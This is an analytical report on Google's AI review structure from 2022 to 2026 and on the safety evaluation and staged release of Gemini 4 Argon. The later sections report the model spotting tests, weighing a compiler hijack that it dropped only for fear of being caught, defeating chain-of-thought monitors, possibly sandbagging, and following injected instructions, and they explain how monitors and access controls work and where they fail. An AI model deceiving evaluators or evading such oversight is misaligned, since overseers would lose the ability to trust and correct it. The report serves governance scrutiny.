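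The AI Principles reviews have a broader scope but are less definite about internal tools. The right to request a review is wide enough to cover software that only Google's staff will use. Google can also restrict a model before launch, as it did in 2022 when it stopped even its own employees from making pictures of people with Imagen.

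## Moving the reviewers: reorganisations from 2022 to 2026

Google moved its AI reviewers four times between 2022 and 2026. A new manager or division can change how freely reviewers object to a launch and how early they hear about it. Google has given reasons for most of these moves but has not published an organisation chart, so some of the reporting lines below come from executives' biographies and press reports.

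| When | Who moved | Reported to before | Reported to after | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Google has not said | Office of Compliance and Integrity | Mainly through product teams that asked for a review or fairness test |
| January 2024 | About 90% of Responsible Innovation | Office of Compliance and Integrity | Trust & Safety, in global affairs | No published change |
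| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google Research, under James Manyika | Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis | Closer to developers, according to Google |
| September 2026 | The DeepMind responsibility team, about 90 people | Google DeepMind, under Koray Kavukcuoglu | Global affairs | Narrower, some of the staff fear |

### Into compliance, then Trust & Safety

Responsible Innovation, the central team for AI Principles reviews, joined the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022. Google wanted "more centralized governance across all Google product areas" and called the move a milestone. The reviewers drew on the office's methods for their new risk framework. They also matched their reviews to the stages of building a machine learning system, from defining the problem to monitoring the finished product.

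Google did not mention any new right for the reviewers to inspect models. It explained that year that a team could visit the experts' office hours or ask for a fairness test during development, then request a review before launch. The teams behind Assistant, Ads, YouTube and Search requested reviews in 2022. Reviewers who work this way can learn a lot about a product, but their information comes from people who want to launch it.

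The compliance office probably reported to Kent Walker, who had announced the review structure in 2018. Stanford Law School's *Kent Walker* (2017) describes him as overseeing Google's legal and compliance affairs and its work with governments. A later, undated biography, Evidence Action's *Kent Walker*, gives his title as president of global affairs and lists "responsible innovation" among his teams.

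In January 2024 Google split its Responsible Innovation team. About 90% of the team's members moved to Trust & Safety, part of global affairs, and its founder, Jen Gennai, left the team suddenly, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Gennai had led user research in Trust & Safety before founding Responsible Innovation, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, so most of her team moved to her former organisation. Judging by the biographies, Walker appears to have been the senior executive in charge before and after the split.

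The team had just finished its busiest year, with more than 500 reviews. Google had already said in its 2023 report that it was working to spread its AI Principles operations "across different functions". It had also begun using a company-wide process to check early product designs against the law, technical standards and the Principles together. Google had a reasonable case for this, because one small team could hardly follow every product that was adding generative AI. But spreading the work makes it harder to say who should have caught a particular mistake.

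Trust & Safety also had urgent work. The Star (2024) reported in March that Google was cutting fewer than 10 jobs from a Trust & Safety group of about 250 while asking its members to stand by over the weekend to fix problems with Gemini's answers. ITPro Today's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* quotes an email in which a manager asked for volunteers for each block of time "so we can activate rapid adversarial testing on high priority topics". Google described the cuts as long planned, and they did not affect the people working directly on Gemini. The email is evidence that Trust & Safety staff could test Gemini at least after its release. However, staff who are fixing a released product have less time to examine the next one before it launches.

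### Closer to the models

In February 2021, after the dispute over Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell's paper on language models, Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, to stabilise them, as Grant and Bass reported in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (2021). When Google combined its Brain laboratory with DeepMind in April 2023, the responsible AI teams stayed with Google Research, according to Fortune (2023). They were therefore outside the new laboratory while it was building Gemini.

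A year later Google moved the responsibility researchers into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future*. In the same memo he transferred the remaining model-building teams from Research to Google DeepMind and made it the source of models for product teams. If the responsibility researchers had stayed behind, they would have had few large models nearby to study.

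Pichai confirmed in the memo that other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust & Safety, and promised more investment in testing there. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* noted that the announcement followed the trouble with Gemini's image generator. Pichai said the changes would create clearer accountability and strengthen the "feedback loop between models, products, and users". The arrangement was simple, with one group close to the models and the other close to the content rules for products, but it put them in separate divisions, a separation Google tried to undo in 2026.

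He ended the memo by telling employees that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". The warning need not apply to a reviewer's objection to a launch, since raising objections is part of the job. But reviewers often deal with disputed subjects such as surveillance and bias, and a cautious one might wonder which objections would count as disruptive.

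### The changes of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind day to day. He became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president and reports to Pichai. In messages to staff, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis said Kavukcuoglu would oversee the Gemini models, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Neither mentioned safety testing or the responsibility team. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, and that he would continue to advise the laboratory's leaders.

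Google was under commercial pressure at the time. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed its planned June launch and that several senior researchers had left for competitors. Pichai told employees they had to "continue to move fast". Some Google Cloud leaders thought Kavukcuoglu's appointment would help Google sell its AI, according to a Reuters report cited in *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves* (Jungco).

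The same day, Jeff Dean, one of the few known members of the ATRC, Google's executive review council, announced that he was leaving to found a company. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), a spokesperson said that his move and Hassabis's were not connected. Three unnamed DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that DeepMind was losing some of its independence as Google absorbed it. One called the change a "small step" in a continuing trend.

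The transfer of the responsibility team became public about three weeks later. Most of the public details come from a Wall Street Journal article, which other outlets relayed. The Journal had seen an internal email and message board discussions. About 90 people would move from Google DeepMind to global affairs in early September. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that they test Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and study how chatbots affect users psychologically. The team was therefore already working on both frontier evaluations and the kind of everyday harm that Google handles under its product rules.

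Some members told managers that the move would make their research less independent and give them less insight into the work of Gemini's developers. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but that Google refused. The company denied that the transfer would affect its safety programmes, and said that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

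There is no public evidence that Kavukcuoglu asked for the transfer or that the leadership change caused it. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the transfer as part of a wider reorganisation. Both changes fit the trend the engineers described, but the transfer may have been planned long before August.

Google said it moved researchers closer to the models in 2024 so that they could do their work better, but in 2026 it said it was moving testers away from the models to bring them closer to other responsibility teams. Both reasons could be sound if Google's needs had changed, but Google did not explain in its statement what had changed or how the testers would keep the benefits of being in the laboratory.

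### What closeness gives and what it costs

The transferred staff feared that losing contact with developers would make it harder to ask the right research questions. A tester can send prompts to a finished model from any building, but it is harder to get early notice of what developers are planning. If Gemini's developers decided to let the chatbot remember a user's conversations for a year, a psychologist who heard about the plan during design could start a long study of lonely users. A week before launch, there would be time for only a short test.

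The Frontier Safety Framework protects some of this access because its rule on testing new frontier models applies whichever division the testers belong to. Later versions of a model are a bigger problem. The people who trained a version are usually the first to notice that it is capable enough to need a full assessment, so weapons testers in global affairs will depend on those developers to tell them.

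The usual argument for separating reviewers from developers is that people find it hard to obstruct colleagues they work with every day, especially if they share a manager who wants to launch. Google's Ethical AI group supports part of this argument. Gebru and Mitchell's team worked in Google Research, alongside the people developing language models, and the company blocked their paper. A team can also lose its independence if it relies on one sympathetic manager and he leaves. The group came to see Samy Bengio, a Research manager, as a key ally, but he resigned in April 2021, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*.

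However, the Bard launch is evidence that distance from developers does not protect reviewers either. By March 2023 Responsible Innovation was in the compliance office, outside the team building the chatbot. The pressure came from above, through Walker, and unnamed employees say that Gennai removed her own reviewers' recommendation to block the release. In both cases senior management could overrule the specialists, whichever part of the company they worked in. Two cases can't settle the question, but they suggest that Google's reviewers lose information when they move away from developers and don't necessarily become more independent.

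The 2026 transfer moved the weapons testers from DeepMind to global affairs, where their pay and promotion no longer depend on Kavukcuoglu. This is the best argument for the transfer, though Google did not make it. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for both the Gemini models and the app, and he took over when the flagship model was late. If the testers had stayed in DeepMind, they would have worked under the executive with perhaps the strongest reason to want their tests finished quickly.

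Google could have treated the testers' reporting line and their access as separate questions. A company's internal auditors don't work for the departments they audit, but they normally have a right to see those departments' records. Google could similarly let the testers report outside DeepMind while giving them access to every new version of a model, a seat in planning meetings and a right to put their recommendation before whoever approves the launch. The company has not announced such rights. Without them, the testers' access depends on the goodwill of developers they no longer work with, and the staff concerns seem justified.

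### One division for both reviews

Google's claim that joining the teams will help is plausible. Most of the former AI Principles reviewers moved to Trust & Safety in 2024, so if they are still there, the people who test models for weapons risks now share a division with people who review products. A psychologist who sees a worrying result below a critical level, such as Gemini 3 Pro's greater use of manipulative cues, can now take it to product reviewers, who can look for the problem in the Gemini app. Product reviewers should also find it easier to warn the weapons testers that a new service lacks a safeguard that a safety case relied on.

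The transfer does not change the rules, though, and Google has not said that product reviewers must act on the frontier testers' findings. The two groups can talk more easily in the same division, but someone still has to be responsible for the harm they discuss.

The transfer may also have created a new gap. If the research teams that stayed in DeepMind run the other frontier tests, such as those for misalignment, Google now splits the testing for a single release decision between two divisions. An analyst would need results from both divisions to judge whether a model could plan a biological attack and also evade oversight.

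Critics are right that global affairs has its own interests. It lobbies governments about AI rules, and a finding that Gemini is dangerous could strengthen the case for a law Google opposes. The division's legal work creates a more immediate conflict. Walker oversees legal, risk and compliance matters as well as government affairs, according to *Kent Walker*, a biography published by the anti-scam organisation GASA. Google is defending itself against two families who blame Gemini for psychological harm, and researchers who study that kind of harm now work in the same division as its lawyers. A candid internal report could help the families' case. Even if no lawyer interferes, a researcher may choose a safer question or write a vaguer conclusion.

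This risk is greater for the psychological research than for the weapons tests. Weapons testers compare a model with a level that Google set in advance, so it would be harder to change the outcome quietly. Researchers who study the effects of chatbots have to decide what to look for, and people outside the team may not notice if a study is never started. Google has vetted its researchers' work on sensitive topics before.

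The division's other duties could also help the testers. Compliance staff worry about fines and scandals, so they may be more willing than a product manager to delay a risky launch. Lobbyists need accurate information, because a company that misleads a government about its models will lose trust when the truth comes out. The AI Principles reviewers have probably worked under the same executive as Google's lobbyists since 2022 or earlier, so the 2026 transfer extended an existing arrangement to the people who test for weapons risks.

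Having one executive over both groups matters most when they disagree with a launch. Walker also became chair of the ATRC, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Kent Walker*. GASA's nearly identical biography uses the name "AI Responsibility Council" instead, which suggests that Google renamed or replaced the ATRC. If Walker still holds both posts, a reviewer who disagrees with him as head of the division would have to appeal to a council he chairs.

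The weapons testers and Gemini's developers are now in different divisions, so the first person with authority over both sides of a dispute is presumably Pichai, who reportedly pressed for faster AI releases before Bard. One alternative is to let the testers take unresolved objections to the audit committee that shareholders proposed for this work in 2024, partly out of concern about how the board resolved tensions between the AI Principles and Alphabet's financial goals. The testers could then appeal to someone outside the management that wants the launch.

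## Gemini 4 Argon: both reviews in one release

Google moved its weapons testers to global affairs in early September 2026. By the end of the month it had announced Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model whose training included finding and repairing security flaws in software. Google released Argon in stages and described its safety in a 14-page model card and a 217-page report. Together they cover everyday product harms and severe risks, so outsiders can see how Google treated both in one release.

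### Two weeks of restricted access

On 30 September, Google said it would withhold Argon from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first outside users were "trusted cyber defenders" in the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted organisations early access to Google's strongest security tools. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that these defenders and Google's internal teams would get a version without cyber guardrails.

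There is good reason to offer such a version, because a hospital's security staff have to do much of what an attacker does, such as proving that a flaw lets someone in. A model that refuses those tasks is of little use to them. Google said Argon had already found a critical flaw in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide, and that earlier frontier models had missed it. The company did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw.

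Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* quotes the company's promise to keep gathering feedback from early testers as it gradually expanded access. The statement does not name an agency, describe any government tests or suggest that officials could delay the release. Still, Google disclosed more than it had about Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it did not answer journalists who asked whether a government institute had tested the model.

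Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* lists four safeguards that Google wanted to strengthen before the wider release: defences against misuse, defences against prompt injection (instructions to the model hidden in a web page, email or code), monitoring for misalignment, and sandboxes. All four concern attackers or a model that gets out of control. The list does not include bias, false information or psychological harm, so there is no public sign that product harms held the release back.

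| Date in 2026 | Who got access | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Selected Fairwind members and Google's internal teams | No cyber guardrails; Google vets the outside organisations |
| 13 October | Paying developers and businesses, and subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra | Strengthened safeguards against misuse |
| Late October | Selected security experts, for the successor model Gemini 4 Carbon | Access through Fairwind first, with the same layers of safeguards |

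In the October release, Pro and Ultra subscribers could use Argon in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the part of Google Search at issue in one of the psychological harm lawsuits. The cheaper plan cost $20 a month in the United States, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Free users still had no access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. The price limits how many people the model can harm and probably keeps out many children, but it is a commercial decision that Google can reverse at any time.

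Google published Argon's model card sooner relative to release than it had Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the card to 13 October, the day of the wider release. Fairwind members had by then had access for two weeks.

### What the two documents cover

Most of the model card deals with ordinary use. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Google sets out its content policies there, gives scores for safety, tone and refusals, and warns that the model can hallucinate, or state false information as fact. The card also briefly summarises the frontier tests.

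Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains full assessments of the risks from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It also includes results on content safety, health, hallucinations and sycophancy, which fall under the product rules. A team building a product on Argon can find both kinds of evidence in one document.

| Harm | What Google reported about Argon | Matching level in the Frontier Safety Framework |
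|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material and other forbidden content | Better than Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
| Bad answers about physical and mental health | Improved | None |
| Hallucinations | Down by more than two thirds | None |
| Prompt injection | Model followed the hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases | None |
| Biological weapons | Could not rule out that the model was approaching the level | CBRN CCL |
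| Cyberattacks | Could not rule out that the model was approaching the level | Cyber CCL |
| Evading human oversight | Could not rule out that the model was approaching the level | Misalignment TCL |
| Manipulation | Not among the levels it said it could not rule out | Manipulation CCL |
| Speeding up AI research | No significant end-to-end acceleration | Acceleration and automation CCLs |

The everyday results are mostly comparisons with earlier models. Hallucinations fell by two thirds, which is a large improvement, but someone asking about a medicine would also want to know how often the model still gets things wrong. That error rate matters more because Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, told Engadget's readers to expect less hedging from Argon in the Gemini app, which is welcome when an answer is right but makes a wrong answer more convincing.

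The prompt injection figure, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, is more useful because it is an actual failure rate. Suppose an agent built on Argon meets 100 hidden instructions that are as hard to resist as those in Google's tests. If each has a 0.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%. Most people will meet far fewer, but Argon can carry out background tasks through more than 40 outside applications, including the shopping service Instacart, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The damage a successful instruction does depends on the product, for example on whether the agent has to ask before it spends money, so application reviewers need to assess it whatever the model's score.

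### How close Argon came to the critical levels

Google's main frontier conclusion, which thezvi quotes from the executive summary, is that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three levels: the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information, and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness (the ability to understand and evade oversight). Google called the model a "significant step up" from earlier Gemini models in the frontier domains.

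The word "approaching" matters because a model near a CCL needs only a response plan, while one that has reached a misuse CCL also needs a safety case and approval before an external release. Google's summary does not make clear which group Argon is in. Google may have treated Argon as if it had reached the levels, since the company tested safeguards and restricted access.

The wording is harder to interpret for the stealth level. TCLs have no alert thresholds, so approaching a TCL has no consequence under the framework. If Argon had reached the stealth level, Google would have needed approval for high-risk internal uses.

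#### Tests that the model can recognise

Mowshowitz found that Argon was much better than its predecessors at recognising when it was being tested, though he thought the evidence on how much this affected the results was mixed. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide how capable it is. In its assessment of CBRN risks, Google examined whether Argon might be deliberately underperforming.

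He also quotes a passage in which Argon considered hijacking a compiler, a program that turns human-written code into software. The model decided against it because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but the reason is worrying because it would do little to deter the model if it believed nobody was watching. One passage is weak evidence of how the model usually reasons, but it shows why good behaviour in a test cannot establish that a model would behave well when it believed it was unobserved.

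#### Manipulation and AI research

Google devoted about fifteen pages of the report to manipulation, more than to CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, but it reported separate results from its misuse safeguard tests only for cyber and CBRN risks. This is consistent with the framework, which lets a model pass without safeguards if it is not near a CCL. The long assessment of manipulation may therefore have little effect on the product. Version 3.1 of the framework has no tracked level for manipulation, so it is up to product reviewers whether to act on a worrying result below the CCL.

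Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. In its publicity, however, Google said that internal teams using Argon submitted over 35% more code written by agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. Both claims can be true, because faster coding does not speed up research much if researchers are mainly waiting for computing power or good ideas.

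Two weeks after the wider release, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that researchers and models were "working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster", according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. The acceleration CCL depends on actual use, so his statement is relevant, even if it is partly marketing. Google should explain how it reconciles the statement with the Argon report's finding.

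Carbon also raises the question of when Google must repeat its tests. Google described it as building on Argon, and it scored 71% on a test of repairing security flaws, compared with Argon's 68%. If both models come mainly from the same original training run, Google may decide that Carbon does not need a full new assessment. DeepMind's index of model cards, which has entries up to 5 November, lists none for Carbon.

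### How findings became conditions

#### Filters and monitors

Google responded to the cyber and biological findings by making the public version harder to misuse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on the day of the wider release, sets out Google's approach. Punto Informatico describes three layers of protection that work while the model is in use. The first analyses the request and the conversation so far. The second uses components inside the model to detect dangerous requests that look harmless. The third follows the model's reasoning and can stop the conversation if it becomes dangerous. After launch, Google also looks for signs of deliberate misuse and can act against a user's account.

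Several layers of safeguards are safer than one because an attacker has to get past all of them, but the layers may share a weakness. If a request for help with a pathogen looks like ordinary vaccine research, a filter and a monitor may both let it through. Google tested how well its safeguards covered cyber and CBRN requests and how well they withstood attack, which is the right evidence to collect. But it keeps many details secret, and Mowshowitz would have liked it to share more.

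For the stealth finding, Google relies on monitors that read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Google also trained Argon to respect system limits, report bad results honestly and stop to ask for confirmation. According to thezvi, Google considers reading the chain of thought one of its most effective techniques and avoids training the model directly against its monitors. Such training could teach the model to hide bad intentions from the monitors instead of giving them up.

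Argon can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when it has a reason to, which weakens this safeguard, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. A monitor should therefore be more reliable against long, complicated sabotage than against short, simple sabotage. An agent may need careful reasoning to corrupt a research project unnoticed, but hardly any to delete a file. Watching the agent's actions helps with the simple cases if the monitor can stop an action before it takes effect.

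#### Fairwind

For people who need the dangerous abilities, Google restricted who may use the model instead of restricting the model itself. It launched the Fairwind programme on 2 September with an earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Flynn (2026) wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the first places would go to governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids, and large technology platforms. The programme already had more than 650 partners.

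Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the rules for access. Google checks an applicant's security history and its "record of ethical operations". Only the organisation's own cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams may use the model, and the organisation must track how they use it. Partners may simulate authorised attacks, take software apart to see how it works and analyse malware, but only for defence or academic research. They may not share or resell their access.

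These rules resemble the ones Google Cloud set for celebrity recognition in 2019, when it checked each customer and planned use by hand. The two kinds of review come closest in Fairwind. After a frontier evaluation found a dangerous ability, Google responded by judging the customer, as it does in a deal review. Google has not said whether its AI Principles reviewers take part in the vetting.

The celebrity service also limited what customers could do, because nobody could add a face to Google's list. A Fairwind partner with a version without cyber guardrails faces no such technical barrier, so Google has to trust it. The risk grows as partners are added, and Google planned to open the programme to hundreds more, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*. If 1,000 organisations each gave access to 20 specialists, 20,000 people could use Google's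 strongest cyber tools, and one careless or dishonest person might be enough to cause an attack.

The rule against offensive use is clear, but it is especially hard to enforce with governments. Many have agencies that defend their own networks and agencies that attack other people's, and staff sometimes move between them. The partner keeps the records on its own employees. Unless Google can inspect those records, it may have as little insight into a government's use of Fairwind as critics fear it has into the Pentagon's use of Gemini.

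#### Outside testing

Google had independent testers examine each of the three misuse domains: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Its assessment of loss of control against the framework's levels has no separate section on outside testing, although outsiders may have contributed in other ways. Independent testing would be especially useful there because Google relies heavily on its own judgement. It reaches its overall assessments of both AI research and loss of control by weighing many kinds of evidence rather than using a single score.

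Mowshowitz thinks this approach works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if its leaders are only trying to look safe. He considered the three leading laboratories' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complained that none of them would commit to anything. That criticism fits Argon well, because Google restricted the model sensibly in September but did not say in advance what result would have kept it restricted in October.

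### Who accepted the remaining risk

In the summary that thezvi quotes, Google says it added mitigations "to ensure our model remains safe to use", but does not say who decided they were sufficient. It was most likely the Launch Review forum, which Google credited in February with approving model releases, but Google's announcements and the press coverage do not name the forum in connection with Argon.

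Google probably had to decide more than once whether to accept the risk of a release, because it gave outsiders a version without cyber guardrails in September and released a protected version to a much larger group in October. The vetting of users could justify only the first decision, and the model's refusals could justify only the second. To judge either decision, someone outside Google would need to know which argument the decision-makers saw.

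The role of the AI Principles is even less visible. The model card refers to "ethics and safety reviews", which could include a review against the Principles. Google said in 2023 that it reviewed all its generative AI projects this way, so Argon probably had one. But nobody has published a result, a condition or a dissenting opinion from such a review, whereas the frontier tests led to restrictions that outsiders can see.

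### The complaint about selective comparisons

Mowshowitz's strongest criticism of the safety report is that Google switches its comparison model between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro so that Argon always wins. He calls sycophancy the clearest case. He also could not work out what some scores meant, and he found the table of capability levels sloppy and confusing.

The report's summary supports part of this criticism. Google compares Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro on forbidden content, but claims elsewhere that Argon "significantly outperforms Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests". Google did change the comparison, but it is harder to establish whether it did so to make Argon look better. Each choice has an innocent explanation, since 3.1 Pro is the earlier model of the larger kind and 3.8 Flash is the more recent model. Google could answer the criticism by publishing every result for all three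 models.

The choice of comparison is especially important for sycophancy, because a comparison with an older model may be the only standard that Argon had to meet. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro had no separate content policy on sycophancy, and the framework has no level for it. The comparison is a very weak standard if Google can choose the older model after seeing the results. A fixed limit, such as a maximum share of false beliefs that a model may endorse in a set test, would be harder to get round.

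The model card's phrase for red-team results, "satisfied required launch thresholds", has a similar problem, and Mowshowitz did not find it reassuring. Google evidently has a pass mark for these tests, but readers who do not know it cannot tell whether Argon passed comfortably or the mark was low.

### What outside rules add

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Google said in July 2025 that it would sign. The safety and security chapter commits signatories to assessing four risks in particular: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These resemble the domains in Google's framework. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks, so European officials may know more than the public about why Google considered Argon acceptable.

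The Code is mainly about severe risks, but it also covers some product harms. Signatories must look for other systemic risks, and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a model's reach and its effects on public health. A regulator could argue that this includes rare psychological harm spread across hundreds of millions of users. Signatories must also report serious incidents, which can include a single death. These reports would help officials count victims, but only after the harm had occurred.

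California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) is narrower. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. Unlike Google, the legislature set numerical thresholds for harm. As enacted, the law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons, certain crimes or loss of control. A chatbot that seriously harmed 500 people, each in a separate conversation, would not meet that definition. The state's Companion Chatbot Law, which the parents of the 13-year-old called Emma are using against Google, deals with product harms directly.

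Google and five other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hindustan Times reported that the companies promised stronger internal controls, monitoring and detection after incidents in which OpenAI's models had left their test environments. The accord also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). The accord's title and background suggest that severe risks were the main concern, although an auditor with a broad mandate could also examine product harms.

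The board committee could let Google's testers take an objection above the executives who want a launch, which they can't do now. The AGI Futures Council already includes Alphabet directors, but it only advises. A new committee would add more if the testers could approach it directly and it could delay a release. The auditor's usefulness will depend on what Google asks it to check. If it checks only whether Google followed the Frontier Safety Framework, it could approve Argon's release without looking at sycophancy, health advice or what happens to a lonely user over several months.
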